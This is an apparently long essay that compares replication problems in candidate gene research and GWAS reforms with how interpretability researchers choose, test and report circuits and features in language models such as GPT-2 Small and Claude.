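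The replications had a success rate of 27%, whereas by chance alone only about 2.5% should be significant in the same direction as the original finding. Some of the interactions may have been real, but selective publication fits the sample sizes better. Larger studies have more power, so they should detect real effects more often, yet the positive replications had a median of 154 people and the negative ones 377. This pattern would be expected if journals published large studies whatever they found and small ones mainly when they were positive.

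Negative replications also seemed hard to publish on their own. Seventeen of the 27 appeared in papers that also reported a new positive interaction, compared with two of the 10 positive replications. The ten negative replications without such a finding had a median sample size of 1,019.

The other possible explanation is that small studies measure stress more carefully, as Caspi and others had argued. Duncan and Keller accept that this might explain part of the difference in sample size, but it doesn't explain why null results so often appeared alongside a new positive one. Their evidence for publication bias, the tendency to publish significant results more readily than null ones, is indirect because nobody could count the unpublished studies, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three patterns.

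The studies were also less independent than they looked. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* reviews 315 papers on gene-environment interactions published between 2002 and 2015. Depending on the type of environment, 67 to 83% of studies reported a significant interaction. But about 70% of the papers used samples that also appeared in other reports, so a reader who counted positive papers would often have counted the same people more than once.

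### When ancestry looks like a gene effect

The problems described so far come mostly from chance and selection. But confounding by ancestry, which geneticists call population stratification, can produce a false link even in a very large study with a single planned test.

Suppose an allele has no effect on height, but 80% of people with northern European ancestry carry it, compared with 20% of people with southern European ancestry. A researcher compares tall and short people. In the tall group, 60% have northern ancestry, compared with 40% in the short group, and the rest have southern ancestry. Then 56% of the tall people carry the allele, compared with 44% of the short people, an odds ratio of about 1.6. That is larger than Kraft and colleagues expect for real effects of common variants on disease, which they put below 1.5. A bigger sample would make this false link more statistically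 significant, and a replication with the same mix of ancestries would find it again.

Something very similar happened with LCT, a gene that affects whether adults can digest milk. *Demonstrating stratification in a European American population* compared tall and short European Americans. A standard check using 178 variants found no sign of stratification, yet an LCT variant whose frequency varies widely across Europe was linked to height. The link was mostly or entirely due to ancestry.

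Because a GWAS measures so many variants, geneticists can estimate each person's ancestry in much more detail and adjust for it. They can also compare relatives, who share the same ancestry. It is hard to say how many candidate gene findings stratification caused. Earlier studies found little of it in populations of European descent, so it was probably a less common cause than chance and selective reporting.

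### What geneticists changed

The main reforms came within a few years of each other. The first successful genome-wide association study appeared in 2005. In 2007, a working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute published standards for replication.

| Weakness | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Weak prior knowledge | Genome-wide scans with a much stricter threshold |
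| Small samples | Consortia that pool data |
| Inflated first estimates | New estimates from independent samples |
| Flexible analysis | A shared threshold and full reporting of methods |
| Loose replication | Same variant, trait, direction and genetic model |
| Selective publication | Results for every variant, and publication of null replications |
| Confounding by ancestry | Adjustment using genome-wide data, and family studies |

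The significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in a search of every common variant in the genome. There are fewer independent tests than variants because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the calculation for people of European descent. Testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests, rounded up to a million.

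In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) estimated a similar threshold, 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, using a different method. They used permutation, which means shuffling the data many times to see what p-values chance alone produces. The threshold should be stricter for people of African ancestry, because their genomes vary more. It also doesn't correct for testing many traits.

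**Consortia.** Most laboratories could not recruit enough people to detect small effects at this threshold, so they combined their data. Consortium members also had to agree on which variants to compare and how to analyse them, which left each team less freedom to vary the test. Kraft and colleagues argue that a planned meta-analysis of several GWAS can itself count as replication if the combined evidence is strong and consistent across teams.

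**Replication standards.** The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, defined what should count as a successful replication:

- a sample big enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect, preferably from an independent dataset
- the same or a very similar trait, in a similar population
- the same variant, or one almost perfectly correlated with it
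- an effect in the same direction and of similar size, found first with the original genetic model

These rules would have disqualified many of the indirect replications of 5-HTTLPR. The group did not require every first report to include a replication, as long as researchers made clear that an unreplicated finding was preliminary. Many prominent journals were stricter. By 2009, according to Kraft and colleagues, they would not publish a genetic association without concrete evidence of replication.

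**Shared results.** The working group also asked researchers to disclose all known replication attempts, including failures, and to release results for every variant they tested. It wanted journals to invite follow-up studies of the findings they published, perhaps within three to nine months, and to print them even if negative. The American Journal of Human Genetics had recently done this with a GWAS of Parkinson's disease, publishing a set of reports that failed to replicate it. A public archive, dbGaP, gave other researchers access to summary data and, with permission, to the underlying records.

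### Which changes mattered most?

No field adopted these reforms one at a time, so we have no clean test of what each contributed. But we can use the false discovery formula to calculate what some of them would have done alone.

| Approach | Prior | α | Power | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical candidate gene study | 1% | 0.05 | 10% | 98% |
| Same, with a much larger sample | 1% | 0.05 | 80% | 86% |
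| Same small sample, with the GWAS threshold | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.0001% | 86% |
| Whole-genome scan at the old threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 80% | 99.98% |
| GWAS | 1 in 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% | 0.6% |

The stricter threshold and the larger samples made the biggest difference, and each depended on the other. Most positive findings would still have been false if only the samples had grown. The stricter threshold alone would have left about one finding for every 17 million tests, and most of those would also have been false. Going from the first row's 10% power at the old threshold to 80% power at the new one takes about 93 times as many people, which means about 32,000 for a study that had 345.

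Scanning the whole genome helped mainly because researchers no longer had to guess where to look and everyone could see how many tests they had run. A candidate gene team could drop a null result without anyone knowing, whereas a GWAS tests all its variants together and can report every result. At the old threshold, though, scanning would have made the false discovery rate worse, because it tests far more variants that have no effect. It therefore didn't solve the problem of weak prior knowledge by itself, although it is often credited with doing so.

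The exact threshold matters less in very large studies. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated relaxing the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Of the extra findings, 18% were false in samples of about 20,000 people and 8% in samples of more than 120,000.

Replication would have helped candidate gene research, but one successful replication would not have been enough. After a single significant result, the typical candidate in the table has about a 2% chance of being real. If an unbiased replication with 80% power then finds a significant effect in the same direction, the chance rises to about 39%, and a second such replication raises it to 95%. A finding from a well-powered GWAS starts above 99%, so replication there mainly guards against problems the formula leaves out, such as laboratory errors and confounding by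 ancestry. It also gives a new estimate of the effect that is less subject to the winner's curse.

Formal pre-registration played only a small part in stopping the false findings. The working group's checklists don't include it. Their closest rule is that researchers who plan to use an easier threshold for some variants, because of their likely biological importance, must declare this before the analysis begins. The pre-registered tests of 5-HTTLPR and the other depression genes came later and helped to settle arguments about old claims. Once 5 × 10⁻⁸ became the standard threshold for GWAS, it provided some of the same protection as pre-registration, because researchers could not adjust it to suit a particular result.

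### How well do GWAS findings replicate?

*Bench Research Informed by GWAS Results* reports that 85% of findings were reproducible when researchers compared UK Biobank results with independent GWAS of nine traits. But *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that only 40% of earlier findings are rediscovered at the full genome-wide threshold. These figures are compatible because a real but small effect can easily miss such a strict threshold the second time.

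Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested whether low power and inflated estimates (the winner's curse) could explain the failures. They found 332 papers that had attempted a replication, but only 100 gave enough information to analyse. If the published effect sizes had been right, about 1,498 of the 1,652 findings in those papers should have replicated at p < 0.05, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888, which was still too high.

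They then looked only at the 707 findings from the 39 papers that used people of similar ancestry in both stages and reported the correct sample size for each variant. The corrected prediction was 458 successful replications, and 457 findings replicated. This check is more informative than a raw replication rate because it compares the number of failures with the number expected if the findings are real. Candidate gene findings for depression failed the equivalent test badly, since the large studies had almost complete power to detect the claimed effects.

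Palmer and Pe'er found that GWAS papers in higher-impact journals tended to report more successful replications than their statistical power could explain, which suggests that GWAS did not fully eliminate publication bias.

### What GWAS still does not give

A replicated GWAS finding usually identifies a region of the genome without showing how that region affects the trait. The marker that passes the threshold may have no effect itself but be inherited along with a variant that does. About 90% of the variants found lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so it is often unclear even which gene is involved. The working group described conclusive replication as only the start of the search for the causal variant, to be followed by detailed sequencing and laboratory work.

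In *Statistical and Structural Replication*, Turkheimer makes a related criticism of an early GWAS of height. Its researchers adjusted for ancestry and concluded that their associations probably reflected "true biological effects". Turkheimer objects that they never explained what this meant, and suspects they confused it with statistical significance. An association can replicate every time and still leave the biology unexplained, much as a patching result can replicate even when the component is mislabeled.

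Findings also transfer unreliably between people of different ancestry. About 88% of the roughly 1.8 million participants (many counted more than once) in the papers Palmer and Pe'er analysed had European ancestry, compared with about 13% of the world's population. In the papers that tried to replicate an effect from one continental group in another, the findings with the most power replicated less often than expected. Palmer and Pe'er attribute this to differences between groups in which variants people inherit together. A marker near a causal variant may predict it well in Europeans but poorly in West Africans.

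If that is the explanation, the underlying biology may often be the same across populations. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* argues that it is, since many associations carry over from one population to another. However, *Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores* warns that polygenic scores, which predict traits from these markers, transfer poorly across populations and predict most of the traits studied only weakly.

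Some ancestry groups have been studied too little to check whether findings replicate in them. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* describes an attempt to replicate known associations in a large and deliberately diverse American study. The researchers tested three of the study's four largest ancestry groups and left out the fourth, people with Latin American ancestry, because the catalogue they used listed no GWAS for that group.

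## How do interpretability researchers choose what to study and what to show?

A candidate gene researcher typically began with a trait that people cared about, such as depression, and had to guess which genes to test. Interpretability researchers often have the opposite problem. They can test almost every component of a small model, but they have to decide which behaviour to explain, and they tend to pick one that looks explainable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small mentioned earlier, which is one of the field's best-known findings. The history of that finding shows where researchers make these choices.

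### Why Mary and John?

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Wang and colleagues call this indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or only outlined complicated behaviours in larger ones, and Wang's team wanted something in between. They chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and can be solved by a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding any that appear twice and outputting the one left.

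The team worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shortly before the paper came out, Redwood published a post, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, asking the public to suggest more behaviours. It wanted tasks that occur in ordinary training text, follow a simple rule and are easy enough for GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in its family, which the post describes as "frankly not that good at most things". The post lists seven kinds of task found so far, including generating acronyms, guessing email addresses and making verbs agree with their subjects. Redwood rated IOI below acronyms because finding every example of IOI in the training text is harder.

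This list is the closest thing to a public record of the alternatives, but it omits how many tasks the team tried to explain and gave up on. Members of the team later compared their approach to searching under a streetlight, and said IOI was probably unrepresentative of how hard most behaviours are to explain.

Choosing an easy task doesn't make a finding false. A geneticist may reasonably study height because it is easy to measure. The danger is greater if researchers try many tasks but publish only those that give a tidy circuit, because readers then can't tell how often the method fails.

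### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of measure as in the Paris example, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts. But its average probability was 49%, so about half the model's probability went to other words, which this measure doesn't include.

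To find the circuit, the researchers developed path patching, which changes only what a head sends along a chosen route, such as straight to the output, whereas ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the head. They took the replacement activations from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. At each step they looked at which words the heads attended to and named each head after its apparent function.

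| Group | Heads | Proposed job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
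| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these jobs varies, but it is strong for the name movers. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

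Removing all three name movers unexpectedly lowered the score by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers "arbitrarily" classed eight heads as backups because they had an effect above 2% and were not already in another group. Only four of these behaved much like name movers. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, gives 28 heads instead of 26, which also suggests that the circuit has no sharp boundary. The circuit's apparent size also depends on the method of counting. The paper reports that the circuit is 1.1% of the model, but this counts each head separately at every position in the sentence. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so 26 is 18% of them.

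### How much did the circuit explain?

The circuit's faithfulness was 87%, but a simpler 13-head version, which left out the backup and negative heads among others, reproduced the behaviour about as well. Faithfulness alone therefore could not show which version was right.

Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, some produced a difference of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's score. The 13-head version did about as badly on this test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

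The explanation did pass another kind of test. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When the researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit. Still, the explanation led to a new prediction that could have failed, and its success is better evidence than another description of the original data.

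### What the study left out

The researchers chose the prompts as well as the behaviour. They used 15 sentence templates, 100 English first names and a short, hand-made list of places and objects, all of them a single token long. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* later tested all 9 million combinations for one of the two word orders and reported that the model gets the answer wrong for some of these names, such as Lisa, which averages over many prompts had hidden.

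Wang and colleagues also limited the search to attention heads and let the feed-forward blocks work as usual. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour, so the blocks clearly matter in ways the circuit doesn't explain. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, the researchers found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names. They reported this and left it for future work. Of the eight backup heads, they chose four to show in detailed plots.

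Few candidate gene papers disclosed as much as Wang and colleagues did. They also tested every attention head instead of a few favourites, so this part of their study was closer to a GWAS than to a candidate gene study. But they did not report how many other tasks, prompt formats and ways of grouping heads they tried, and readers of candidate gene papers lacked much the same information.

IOI also became a standard choice, as 5-HTTLPR did in psychiatry. Other researchers have reanalysed the circuit and tested it on new prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies IOI in GPT-2 Small partly because success is easy to score and there is existing work to compare with. Each new study gives later ones more to compare with but adds little evidence about other behaviours.

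### A model obsessed with a bridge

Most people who have heard of interpretability probably know it from demonstrations. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demo, reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said that being able to find and alter features like the one for the bridge made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

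The feature came from an SAE with about 34 million features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains that the effect was produced by fixing the feature at ten times its highest recorded value. The demo therefore shows that the feature can push the model towards the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

The bridge feature was one of four that the paper used as opening examples. Templeton and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and said they were not meant to be representative. They then explored many others, including a more abstract one that responds to errors in computer code. They illustrated each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's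 Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most text that activates the feature is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security".

The paper also contains evidence that does not depend on hand-picked features. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using another Claude model to explain each one and predict when it would be active. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average. But about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. And although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, the researchers found SAE features for only about 60% of them. These results are much better evidence than the bridge example of how well the method works in general, but they are much harder to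 turn into a public demo.

### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. They used a method called attribution graphs. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then graphed how the active features influence each other and the output, removed the less important parts and grouped related features by hand.

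For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" both through "Texas" and by a more direct route. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the "Texas" step in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

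Another case study examined how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature could make the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the replacement model missed the features. Similarly, defenders of the 5-HTTLPR findings could always blame null results on poor measurement of stress.

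Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about how they selected their examples. They estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They do not report the total number of prompts. They describe the published cases as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

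The estimate of a quarter describes how often the method gives researchers an explanation they find satisfying. Some of those explanations could be wrong, and the estimate does not measure how many, as a false discovery rate would. The main protection against wrong explanations is the intervention experiments on the original model. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But they did not pre-register their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, and they say their view that the method revealed things they would not have guessed is subjective.

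They also defend this style of research. A companion paper evaluates the method more systematically, but they believe qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", much as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible.

### Can a hand-picked example be good evidence?

Olah and Jermyn give the fullest version of this defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that interpretability is too young for researchers to know what they should measure, so a precise number may track the wrong thing. Their team once tried a change to SAE training that looked promising in the summary statistics, and found a problem with it only by looking at individual features.

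Instead of statistical significance, some interpretability researchers propose relying on the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the instrument. The cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope were real, even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. The researchers also warn that people doing qualitative research can very easily fool themselves. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, look highly structured only because they copy the image's structure.

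This is a good argument for claims that something exists. One clear case of a model planning a rhyme shows that the model can do so, even if the researchers discarded many other poems. The argument would not have helped most candidate gene findings, because chance can easily produce a modest difference in depression rates between two small groups. It is also weaker when researchers claim that a mechanism is common, because they need to count the failures too, or that they have interpreted it correctly, because several explanations may fit even a striking pattern.

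The critics mostly address these broader claims. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, calls the work behind the bridge demo useful science but says it relies on "streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". Two weeks before the paper came out, he had published ten predictions about it. Only the three he thought more likely than not came true, slightly fewer than the total of about 3.7 implied by his probabilities, and he wrote that the paper had underperformed. He wanted something more ambitious, such as using SAEs to make a set of changes chosen in advance and comparing the results with those of other methods. Readers replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that eye-catching results help attract interest to the field. Casper's criticism fits the showcased features better than the randomly sampled comparison with neurons.

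Casper had earlier made a similar objection to IOI. Suppose Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives roller skates to someone. The rule of discarding repeated names would give "Alice". He found that GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Charlie", so the model must identify indirect objects in some way the rule doesn't describe. He also pointed out that if researchers don't explain how they chose a task, readers cannot rule out that they tried several and kept the one that worked.

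AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott, looks at the field's record over a decade. It lists five methods or findings that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- images designed to show what a neuron responds to, which were often hard to interpret unless someone had picked the best ones
- saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the model
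- a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts
- a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that took months to find and worked less well when the task format changed slightly
- SAEs, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent

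The essay concludes that none of the field's findings "have stood the test of time". That goes further than the evidence, because the essay's list of disappointments is also hand-picked. The 2002 review of genetic associations included all the links that could be found and counted how many had replicated consistently. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability. The essay also recommends a rival approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

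The field also has no benchmark that measures whether someone has understood a model. Researchers who want to make models more capable can test a new technique on shared benchmarks, and one that doesn't work will usually score poorly. Interpretability researchers can build models with a known mechanism and check whether a method finds it, but a deliberately installed mechanism may be unlike those that ordinary training produces. A persuasive but wrong explanation can therefore survive until someone decides to test it.

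### An audit of 30 papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how interpretability papers support causal claims. Any such claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to establish the cause. For example, a patching experiment may assume that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu argue that papers should list these assumptions and test at least one.

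The audit began with ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods and coded by one person. It was then extended to 30 papers from conferences, workshops, preprints and Anthropic's research site, and two people coded each paper independently. The coders recorded whether the abstract made a causal claim, whether the paper stated its assumptions, whether it included a test that could prove the claim wrong, and whether it used a measure such as faithfulness instead of stating assumptions.

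None of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 relied on a substitute measure, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, and an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper stated its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

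The smaller audit is more informative here because it covered the main text. None of its ten papers had a section dedicated to assumptions, although six discussed theirs in part. Some of the audit's coding is still doubtful. Lin and Liu record no test in the IOI study that could have disproved its claim, yet Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported those they found. Lin and Liu also say that the study patched 10 heads.

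The audit supports the conclusion that interpretability papers rarely state their causal assumptions in one place, but it did not examine selection. To estimate how much selection affects the field, researchers would need to know how many behaviours, prompts and models each team tried before choosing what to publish. Most papers don't report those numbers.

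## Would a second analyst find the same mechanism in the same model?

Two research teams studying the same behaviour in the same model, with the same prompts, can still report different circuits, because each team chooses how to search for a circuit and how to score what it finds. Candidate gene researchers had similar freedom, which helped them "replicate" false findings. Interpretability researchers can measure how much these choices matter by rerunning the analysis on the same model with thousands of different combinations of methods.

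### From 87% to over 100%

The indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with other methods. They list six choices that a researcher makes in any such test:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE features |
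| What to ablate | A part's whole output (a node), what it sends to one other part (an edge), or a full path through the model |
| What to put in its place | Zero, an average, random noise or the activation from another prompt |
| Where in the prompt | Every token or only certain positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one |
| Which set | The circuit or everything outside it |

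The researcher also has to choose a metric, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two made the same choices.

Wang's team had ablated whole heads at particular positions by replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This result is awkward because Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of specific connections, so ablating edges is arguably the better test of their hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from other prompts lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position.

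Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang's team averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The scores for single prompts also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit did not match the model on many prompts despite its good average.

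Some of these disagreements arise because analysts are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if analysts replace its activation with one from another input, which leaves this information intact, but essential if they set the activation to zero, which destroys it. An earlier team had tested three automatic search methods that relied on swapped activations, but scored them against an answer key based on zeroed ones, so all three seemed to get the circuit partly wrong. When scored against an answer key based on swapped activations, all three recovered the circuit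 perfectly.

In the indirect object task, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts leaves that part intact and tests only how the model chooses between the names. Two analysts could therefore report different circuits and both be right, as long as each states what the circuit is meant to explain.

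### 7,561 claims about one task

Miller and colleagues changed a few choices at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity*, the multiverse analysis by Ajay Pravin Mahale mentioned earlier, tested every combination. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation. He again used the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, fixed the plan in advance and took every option from published code. The options covered the search method, the type of ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed.

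One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program generated a standard statement of where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements occurred. The most common (41%) described a distributed circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next (28%) described a sparse circuit mostly in the late layers.

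Two specifications picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The circuits had even less in common. The median pair shared 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance for two circuits of the median size.

The disagreement rate comes from a simple formula:

disagreement = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses and nₖ is the number that reached claim k. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two analysts agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them, so the disagreement is 62/90, or 69%.

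Now suppose the five analysts who said "early" had all found large circuits and the other five had all found small ones. Comparing only analysts whose circuits are the same size leaves 20 pairings among the large circuits and 20 among the small ones. The same 28 pairings agree, so the disagreement falls to 12/40, or 30%, even though no analyst has changed their answer. Most of the original disagreement was between analysts who had found circuits of different sizes.

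In Mahale's data, holding circuit size fixed also reduced the disagreement, from 73.2% to 27.5%, or to 27.1% if the statement mentions only the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 42% of the time, so the search methods had found something real. When size was not held fixed, the random circuits looked more consistent than the discovered ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every part of the model and always gets the same statement.

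The 27% figure probably understates the disagreement, though. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges got the same statement, so they could not disagree with others of their size. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit that includes nearly a third of them explains very little. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, Mahale's figures imply a disagreement of about 45% among circuits of the same size, compared with 70% for random circuits.

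Standardising the metric alone reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59%, and standardising any other single choice left at least 70%. The choices that determine a circuit's size were different from those that determine the statement. The type of ablation and the source of the corrupted prompts together accounted for most of the variation in size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%.

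The 73% figure does not measure how often two published papers would disagree, because a multiverse analysis gives every combination the same weight, including combinations that no team would choose or publish. Mahale also studied only one task in one small model, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

### Different circuits that do the same job

If two circuits share few edges but do the same thing, the disagreement may not matter much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model receives a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should output D.

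The researchers built separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that patches edges one by one and discards those with little effect on the output, and kept its settings fixed within each model. They used three fresh sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

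In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, and two from the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, not from how common the words were.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit by adding them to the core that all the circuits shared. These edges improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band, so they were not specialised for rare or common words. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

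They also ran a positive control, as Culverhouse and colleagues had done with stress and depression. They trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. This makes a failure to find specialisation in Pythia more convincing.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to size, because the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. They also found that a looser scoring method, which keeps everything a selected component sends out instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Using it, they would have missed most of the differences between circuits.

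### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale had anticipated the argument that different circuits might do the same job, and tested it with Bayat Makou and colleagues' measures of agreement, but found the opposite of what they did. Any two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on about 60% of prompts, but chance would produce nearly all of this agreement given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015.

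| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task and models | Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small | Copying in five Pythia models |
| What varied | Mainly methods and settings | Prompts |
| Accuracy of the circuits | About 51% for the smallest, 95% for the largest | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model |
| Test of function | Do two circuits succeed on the same prompts? | Does a circuit also work on other kinds of prompt? |
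| Answer | Barely more than by chance | Mostly yes |

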